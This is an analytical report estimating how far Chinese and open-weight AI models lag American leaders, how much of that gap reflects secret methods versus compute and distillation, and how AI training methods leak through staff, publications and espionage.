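Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American models in capability by about seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four months to fourteen. This lag reflects every difference between the leader and the follower, including chips, data and staff as well as secret methods, so estimating how much of it is due to secrets requires estimating the effect of the other differences.

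### How analysts measure the lag

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a closely related measurement. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of them.

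The average lag by this test was four months, up from three in a similar analysis of 2023 to 2025. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months. The difference in scores averaged 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out eight and a half months apart, so four months is probably an underestimate.

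*How far behind are open models?* uses a simpler method. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a score threshold on a benchmark and an open model reaching the same threshold, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points. Based on about 110 such crossings on 17 benchmarks, the lag in 2026 was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, or fail to keep the test questions out of the training data.

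The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar discrepancy when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model was about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which it fixed in advance and which included unpublished tests. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

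Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI has also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the "private" benchmarks. Private results are still the better guide for a state that worries about how well a model can handle unfamiliar problems.

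In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested open models on hacking, one of the capabilities a state might fear most. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

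| Source | Follower | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, early 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five domains, some tests unpublished | 8 |
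| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 |

### One model, several lags

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that a popular ranking of text models placed Kimi K3 above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. The article suggested that the supposed American lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed.

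Kimi K3's lag depends heavily on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put it at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest leading models at hacking. Cloutier and colleagues note that Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmark, but they prefer Fable for daily work.

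All these lags compare the follower's newest model with an older model from the leaders, so they measure how long followers took to match advances they have already matched. How long the leaders' newest advances will last has to be forecast. By extending the trend in Chinese ECI scores, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, in about March 2027. That would be a lag of eleven months, twice the measured lag. The forecast relies on an approximate score for Mythos and assumes the trend continues, but it is closer to what a state needs to know about a leader's current advantage.

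### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up about twice as fast in each era of AI development as in the one before. They define each era by what developers were mainly improving, and measure how long open models took to match its first leading closed model. In the era of scaling up pre-training, open models took almost 17 months, until July 2024, to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the era of reasoning models, they took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

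Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the last step is a halving only if one counts from Opus 4.5. The result also depends on which benchmarks define an era. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's results as showing a widening gap. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. In AISI's hacking measurements, by contrast, open models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 but 4 to 7 months behind more recently. These results do not support assuming that secrets now last half as long as they did two years ago.

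### Separating compute from technique

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure directly how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from each developer's methods. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the model's score after a correction for guessing and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which suits scores that cannot go above 100%. The term δ is the same for all models released in one of three periods and captures progress that all developers share. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer, and Mertens and colleagues call it the "secret sauce". Whatever remains is ε, the peculiarity of the individual model.

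They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, for example from a score of 50% to one of 69%. Any of the other terms can then be restated as an efficiency multiplier. For a developer,

M = 10^(ν/β)

Microsoft's ν is 1.41, which gives a multiplier of about 60.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than technique. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. A roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's methods and Meta's added 0.3. Factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3, meaning that GPT-4.5 did poorly for its compute. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is the basis for the claim that scale explains 80 to 90% of frontier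 performance.

Compute's share would be a poor guide to secret leads under a compute limit. It is high because compute rose 5,000-fold, enough to outweigh almost any improvement in methods. If an agreement held compute fixed, compute would contribute nothing, but a secret method with a tenfold multiplier would still raise the log-odds by 0.79. The 0.3 that Mertens and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's methods corresponds to a 2.4-fold multiplier over Meta's, which a state setting a bound on secret leads could not ignore.

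The compute figures for closed models are also uncertain. Most are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Its figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a later model that xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the listed compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and most of the model's apparent inefficiency would disappear. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from this website, and compute was still the main driver. But this removed many of the closed models, whose developers are the most likely to have secrets.

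A more serious limitation is that the 809 models include no reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. The study therefore omits the most valuable known secret of that period. When they added the ten back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

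### Why a 61-fold difference is not a secret frontier lead

In the study, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. That figure does not measure how much more a secretive rival could get out of its compute by using undisclosed techniques.

It compares Microsoft and Nvidia with small developers, many of them non-profits or hobbyists who adapted somebody else's model. A secret lead is measured against the best public methods, and small developers often do much worse than those.

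Microsoft and Nvidia also owe their high multipliers largely to small models. The smallest model in the study from a major developer to reach a 15% score was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, which is only enough to train 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then using that larger model as a teacher. The compute figure leaves out the larger model's training. Mertens and colleagues deliberately count teacher models as part of the secret sauce, which is reasonable for a study of competition between companies, but a secretive leader has no stronger model to learn from.

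The methods were not necessarily secret, either. Microsoft described in public papers how it trained its small Phi models on carefully filtered web pages and text written by other models. Training on textbook-like material should help particularly on MMLU-Pro, which consists of exam questions. The study got different results on a mathematics benchmark, where it found a larger role for developers' own methods, so a multiplier from one test does not apply to capability in general.

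For the leading developers, the multipliers are much smaller. OpenAI's methods are estimated to be about 10 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times, which would make OpenAI between 4 and 5 times as efficient as DeepSeek. A separate fit to the 61 largest models from major developers gives nearly the same ratio. At g = 3, this is a lead of almost a year and a half. But the data don't justify much confidence in that estimate, because a rough 95% interval for OpenAI's multiplier over small developers runs from 0.2 to about 550.

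Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this gap comes from measurement error and from tuning models to the test. But if even a small part of it reflects real differences between training runs, a rival's best model could be considerably more capable than the rival's average efficiency suggests.

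### Distillation hides part of the gap in methods

Distillation shortens a follower's lag without revealing any of the leader's methods, so the more a follower distils, the more its lag understates how far behind its methods are.

In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development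 strategy and alleges that it made training a leading model much faster and cheaper.

The accusers have commercial and political reasons to make distillation look important. Anthropic's count of accounts and exchanges is good evidence that distillation happened, but it does not show how much the resulting models improved. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1, but DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Both statements could be true only if DeepSeek used the outputs of American models in some other way.

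Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign of copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links it to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled from Anthropic. If American companies' safeguards block many hacking requests, a follower would find this skill harder to copy than ordinary programming. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. As scaling01 points out, none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 covered it.

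How much compute distillation saves is hard to measure, because estimates from different tests can vary too widely to show much about general capability. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI looked at versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Distillation was equivalent to using several times the pre-training compute on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but several orders of magnitude more compute on the competition problems in MATH.

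The gains seem smaller in broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed too, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit for distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities.

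Distilling a model takes a modest amount of text. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would be 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. But the student model has to be large enough. A 32-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME maths exam, close to R1's own 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. A student trained on the teacher's answers may also need its own reinforcement learning to reason well in new situations.

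Even a fourfold saving would shorten the lag considerably. If compute quadruples each year and g is 3, the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so a fourfold saving equals log 4 / log 12 = 0.56 years of progress. A follower that looks seven months behind would be nearly fourteen months behind without distillation.

### Followers' smaller budgets exaggerate it

Most followers have much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. At the growth rate above, a tenfold disadvantage alone would produce a lag of about eleven months, which is longer than nearly all the measured lags.

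Chinese developers have therefore made up part of their disadvantage. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has an ECI of 148 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, has an ECI of 150 and took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, by a speculative estimate. Moonshot thus came close to OpenAI's result with about an eleventh of the compute. Six months of ordinary progress at g = 3 would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7.

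This could mean that Moonshot had better methods than OpenAI, but Epoch AI is sceptical that developers with little compute generally innovate faster. Such developers do have a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and they have produced several useful methods, including DeepSeek's GRPO. But finding good methods takes many experiments, which together use more compute than final training runs. Richer companies can also test whether a method works at large scale, and they pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with plenty of compute.

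Copying the leaders' methods helps, but probably not enough to make up a factor of ten. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which is indirect evidence that some of the leaders' methods stay secret. If the two companies could get those methods from gossip or new employees, they would not need to do so much of their own research. The leaders can also copy methods from the papers that open-model developers publish.

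Distillation helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI concludes that it probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and that developers with a tenth of the compute are unlikely to compete fully at the frontier. Epoch does not rule this out, because another breakthrough like reasoning training could make it possible.

### Models held back after training

Lag measurements use release dates. If the leaders wait longer than their followers to release a finished model, their real lead is longer than the measured one.

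OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it, but more recent models have reached the public sooner. OpenAI published results for its o3 reasoning model on 20 December 2024, and customers could use it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. During those four months, outsiders knew o3's scores but could not test the model or distil from it.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026. Employees had access to a version of it, possibly not the final one, from 24 February, according to scaling01. Anthropic launched it 42 days later, on 7 April, through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. The public got Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after employees got Mythos. Cloutier and colleagues put the wait at 114 days, assuming training ended in mid-February. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos has an ECI of 161 and Fable 160, and Fable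 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model at least as capable as Fable for about three and a half months before Fable's release.

Followers also take time to release a model after training it, so only the difference between their delay and the leader's counts toward the lead. American companies seem to test for longer, and scaling01 guesses that this adds about a month. Allowing the full three to four months is more cautious, especially when a leader restricts its best model to selected customers. The methods are older still, because a developer needs them before training starts.

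### How large a method gap the lag implies

These corrections can go into one formula. Let G be the yearly growth in the leaders' effective compute, t the lag in years, R the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and D the compute that the follower saves by distillation. The leader's efficiency multiplier over the follower is then

M = D × G^t / R

A longer lag or more distillation implies a larger gap in methods, and a larger compute disadvantage implies a smaller one. The table uses G = 12. Its last column converts M into years of progress at g = 3.

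| Lag | Leader's compute advantage (R) | Follower's saving from distillation (D) | Leader's multiplier (M) | Equivalent lead in methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10 | None | 0.4 | None |
| 7 months | 10 | 4 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| 9 months | 10 | 4 | 2.6 | 10 months |
| 9 months | 3 | 4 | 8.6 | 2 years |

The middle two rows are the most plausible because developers almost certainly distil and private benchmarks suggest a lag of eight to ten months. If algorithmic progress is faster (g = 10 and G = 40), the multipliers rise to 3.4 and 6.4, but the leads stay at about 6 and 10 months. Adding up to four months for models held back from release gives 10 to 14 months.

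The estimate depends most on R, the leaders' advantage in compute, which outsiders know poorly. Epoch AI has good data on the training compute of many open models but only rough guesses for a few recent closed ones. If R is closer to 3 than to 10, most of the lag must come from technique, and the lead could be about two years. The open-weight developers in these comparisons also have unpublished methods, so publicly known methods are somewhat behind theirs, and the leaders' undisclosed lead is larger by that amount.

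## How do AI methods leak, and could a determined developer prevent it?

Leading AI companies seem to be about a year ahead of their followers in methods. One reason the lead isn't longer may be that methods leak. Researchers change employers and talk to friends at rival companies, papers and products reveal some methods, and spies try to steal others. A developer that wanted a longer lead would have to stop these leaks, and a government could stop more of them than a company could.

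### Staff moves and gossip

Google can stop departing researchers from taking files, but they still remember which experiments worked and which failed. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer and helped develop mixture-of-experts models, left Google for OpenAI. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) describes him as co-lead of Google's Gemini models. Long Yue (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that he had led pre-training for the newest generation of Gemini and would work on new architectures at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that a Nobel laureate at Google DeepMind left within the same 48 hours.

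An employer can sue when staff leave for a rival, but a trade-secret claim requires proof that somebody acquired the information by improper means, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026). Reverse-engineering a product or piecing together public information is legal. xAI sued OpenAI over staff it had lost, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case without letting xAI amend its complaint again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

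Apple also sued OpenAI in July 2026, and later alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its confidential information, as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports. OpenAI countersued in November, claiming that Apple learned of its plans from an employee who spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). By OpenAI's count, 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI. The dispute concerns hardware devices rather than training methods, but it shows how many people can carry knowledge from one company to another.

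Methods also leak through employees who stay in their jobs. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes that he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. GPT-4's architecture reached the public through this kind of talk. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers named insider leaks and a culture of boasting among the reasons companies find it hard to keep advances secret.

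### Papers, weights and products

Until a few years ago, AI companies published most of their methods, including Google's Transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling rule. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research papers, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." If such an embargo covered everything a company discovered, it would by itself create a six-month lead, or a multiplier of 1.7 at g = 3.

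Other evidence suggests that the leading companies disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest systems. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, though part of the drop came from stricter criteria. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

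The evidence from paper counts is more mixed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded more than 11% of AI papers in 2020, and that this share has since fallen by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) found that the share of papers at five leading conferences with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Academic research has become more open while the companies with the most compute have become more secretive. The companies' secrecy matters more to a state estimating a secret lead, because the methods they withhold include those they have tested at the largest scale.

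A company that releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) also reveals the architecture, because nobody can run the model without it. Mistral's release of Mixtral gave other developers a working mixture-of-experts design. Weights reveal much less about training. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index. Shlegeris notes that such developers still keep their data mixes secret.

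Outsiders can learn something even from a model they can only query. Users of OpenAI's o1 could see that it reasoned before answering, which was enough for competitors to start working on it too. Researchers have also worked out the embedding tables of some OpenAI models by sending them ordinary queries, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. That exposes one component of the finished model but not how OpenAI trained it.

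### Theft

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, while negotiating with one Chinese technology company and founding another. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, nearly two years after the copying began. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

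The stolen documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. They would help someone build an AI supercomputer, which Ding told investors he could do. Neither Ding's conviction nor the lawsuits against OpenAI established that a training method had been transferred.

That is weak evidence that such thefts are rare. Ding had to move thousands of pages, and the copying left records, but a spy stealing the idea behind o1 would have needed to remember only a few sentences.

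### What decides how long a method stays secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied this problem for RAND, an American research institute. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day meeting in May 2025 and ten through remote worksheets. They also interviewed eight experts. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was for five classes of attacker and how well various defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or unnecessarily strict.

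Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research. Most of the others specialized in security, from software and hardware to espionage. The group's ratings are therefore better evidence about how attackers get in than about how much security measures would slow researchers down.

The resulting catalogue has 44 kinds of attack, 38 of which RAND had already listed in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Most of the six new ones work because an idea, unlike a huge file of weights, can leave in someone's head or in a photograph. The six include recruiting former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, in which an agent steers a friendly technical conversation toward something secret. The experts worried most about attacks that work through people. They also judged that even an amateur with $1,000 could use several routes, such as exposed passwords and former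 employees.

Four properties determine how hard a method is to protect:

- **Size.** A training trick may fit into a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** Each additional person who needs the method for their work is another possible leak.
- **Medium.** A method may exist in code, documents, slides or only in a researcher's memory, and each calls for a different kind of theft.
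- **Observability.** Outsiders can infer some methods from a product's behaviour or speed, but not others.

A fifth property is shelf life, which is how long the method stays valuable to those who have it. It depends on how soon something better replaces the method and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think shelf life ranges from weeks to years.

A developer can limit access, keep methods out of documents and avoid releasing products that reveal them, but it cannot make a simple idea complicated or stop other people from having it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the Transformer's attention mechanism is one of the most valuable ideas in the field, and it is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

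### Five levels of security

The RAND study describes the minimum level of security that would probably be enough against each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' resources, at most | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
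| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment; shielded rooms; travel rules |
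| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security clearances; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

The main defence at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the methods among groups so that few people know all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies probably have the first two levels already, and compare level 3 to what defence contractors do. They expect levels 4 and 5 to change how an organisation works and probably to require a government's help. Even level 5 is no guarantee, since they say only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most top-priority operations.

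At level 4, researchers need approval to travel abroad and must report any relationship that someone could use to pressure them. They may work remotely only from a few approved offices, and guards can search their bags when they leave secure areas. Security staff check their papers and social media posts before publication. They also combine records of researchers' travel, meetings and messages to look for signs of disloyalty. No one can open the most sensitive material alone. The rules also ban AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers, which is a serious loss only for a developer without a strong model of its own.

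Level 5 goes much further. Researchers may discuss sensitive methods only in approved secure places, even with colleagues. They need a government clearance or an equivalent, may have to live at or next to the site, and may lose the right to travel to some countries. Those in the most sensitive compartments can work in only one and need a formal review to move to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule especially hard on AI research, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

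The study does not estimate how much all this would slow research. Its experts mostly agreed that the top levels are both effective and costly, but disagreed about when the protection is worth it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a 10% slowdown as an example in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Suppose a developer's own discoveries would triple its efficiency in a year. At 90% speed they would improve it 2.7-fold (3^0.9), and at half speed 1.7-fold (3^0.5). If nobody else found the same methods, even the developer working at half speed would have a bigger lead than one that worked at full speed and leaked everything. A company that depends on releasing products quickly might still reject the slowdown, but a state that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival has much more reason to accept it.

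### How much insiders know that outsiders don't

Shlegeris tried to quantify the secrets that leading companies hold today. He imagined choosing between a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months. He would be indifferent between the two if n were 2.5 months, judging only by how much the information would help him make AI safer. This is a personal guess, though the median answer from the company employees he asked was similar, and he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

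He considered three areas: safety work, the capabilities of unreleased models, and algorithms. Safety work contributed most, including the details of how companies train a model's character. He ranked algorithms last because he thinks companies have few big secrets there and doubts that such secrets matter much for safety.

An estimate of 2.5 months is therefore too low for a secret lead. A method that halved the cost of training would count for little on Shlegeris's scale if it taught him nothing about safety. He is also an unusual outsider because he already hears a lot of gossip. An ordinary employee also doesn't know everything. Shlegeris thinks being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the company's chief executive. If foresight scales in the same way, the chief executive would be up to five months ahead of him.

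Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink in the near term, because competition forces companies to release models sooner. OpenAI probably could not hold back a leading model for seven months again, as it did with GPT-4. But he warns that the trend could reverse if one company pulls ahead, for instance because its AI systems speed up its research. A company confident of its lead would have less reason to release anything, and gossip might stop. Two months of private information would also be a bigger advantage if progress were faster. Some researchers expect companies to withhold models in this way. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer in the 2026 interviews, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a release.

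### Aschenbrenner's warning and what followed

Aschenbrenner thought secret methods mattered much more. He put algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, plus gains from techniques that make better use of a trained model. He expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones by default, and argued that their secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute, if they could protect them. At 3.2-fold a year, that is two to four years of progress.

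He also thought the companies protected these secrets very badly. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. Researchers talked about them at parties in San Francisco, he said, and a Chinese company could hire somebody who knew everything. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the companies would leak the key breakthroughs for human-level AI to China.

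But he believed AI companies could prevent this. Perhaps only dozens of people at each company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though employees told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. Their task is easier than an AI company's, though, because they don't sell a product that shows customers how the method works.

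Aschenbrenner was right that the leading companies would stop publishing their most important methods, and right to list reinforcement learning among the likely sources of the next breakthrough. DeepSeek published a working recipe for reasoning training in January 2025, within a year of his essay. But no public evidence shows that DeepSeek stole the recipe, and its own earlier research and OpenAI's announcement of o1 could explain how DeepSeek developed it.

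The large gap he expected between countries has not appeared. Chinese models trail American ones by months, and the leaders' advantage in methods is probably closer to one year than to four. He predicted a large gap only if the companies kept their secrets, so its absence does not refute him. But the gap would also be missing if he was wrong, either because the secrets were never worth that much or because capable competitors soon find the same ideas themselves.

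It fits less well with the most extreme claim he quotes, the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. MiniMax and Zhipu spent heavily on their own experiments, which suggests that they, at least, had no such access, though an intelligence agency might not share stolen material with its own country's companies.

Aschenbrenner wrote that Ding's arrest was probably "the tip of the iceberg". The trial confirmed the theft, but no similar conviction involving training methods has followed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether security has improved much since 2024. Shazeer's move shows that a rival can still hire someone who knows as much as almost anyone about how a leading model was made.

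### Which secrets a state programme could keep

Compact ideas that show in a product are the hardest methods to keep secret, and large, intricate sets of training details that leave no outward trace are the easiest. The cases known to outsiders fit this pattern, but they would not include a method that never leaked.

| Method | Size | Visible in the product? | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
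| Reasoning training | A few sentences | Yes | OpenAI released o1, and others reproduced it |
| GPT-4's mixture-of-experts design | A short idea with many settings | Partly, from its speed | People talked |
| Chinchilla scaling | One formula | No | DeepMind found and published it |
| Leading companies' data preparation | A large pipeline | Hardly | Mostly still secret |

A closed state programme would change this ranking. If it released no products, outsiders could not see that its models reasoned before answering, so reasoning training would be no more visible than a recipe for filtering data. The method would still be short enough for one person to leak, so the programme's secrecy would depend mostly on its staff.

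A state also has more power over its staff than a company does. OpenAI could not stop an employee from joining a competitor, but a state can refuse to let its researchers leave the country and imprison those who talk. It can therefore impose the travel bans, clearances and on-site housing of level 5 without losing its best people to a rival, though some may avoid the programme. Agencies that make and break codes have worked under similar rules for decades.

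Such a programme could not be secure from the start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the buildings and clearances for level 5 can take years to arrange. The first researchers would probably come from companies and universities, and their former colleagues would know many of the same methods. Only what the researchers discovered after the programme was secure could become the kind of secret lead that a worst-case bound has to cover.

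The programme would also attract the most capable spies. The state trying to set a bound may have an intelligence service able to mount the billion-dollar operations that level 5 is meant to withstand. If that service obtained a method, the state could account for it in estimating the rival's capability, even while the public knew nothing of it. No level of security would prevent independent discovery, which ended the secrecy of the Chinchilla scaling rule.

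## How long have technical secrets lasted when nothing was released?

Outsiders can tell how long the secrets behind o1, GPT-4 and Chinchilla scaling lasted only because those secrets got out. A method that is still completely secret appears in no record, so the known cases make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose AI developers made ten discoveries in 2020 and kept five secret for one year and the other five for twenty. An observer in 2026 would know about only the first five and would conclude that secrets last one year, when the true average is 10.5 years.

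Fields with a longer history offer better evidence, especially if someone kept a discovery secret for years and it later became public. Cryptography is the obvious field to examine, because intelligence agencies employ mathematicians to make discoveries and keep them secret.

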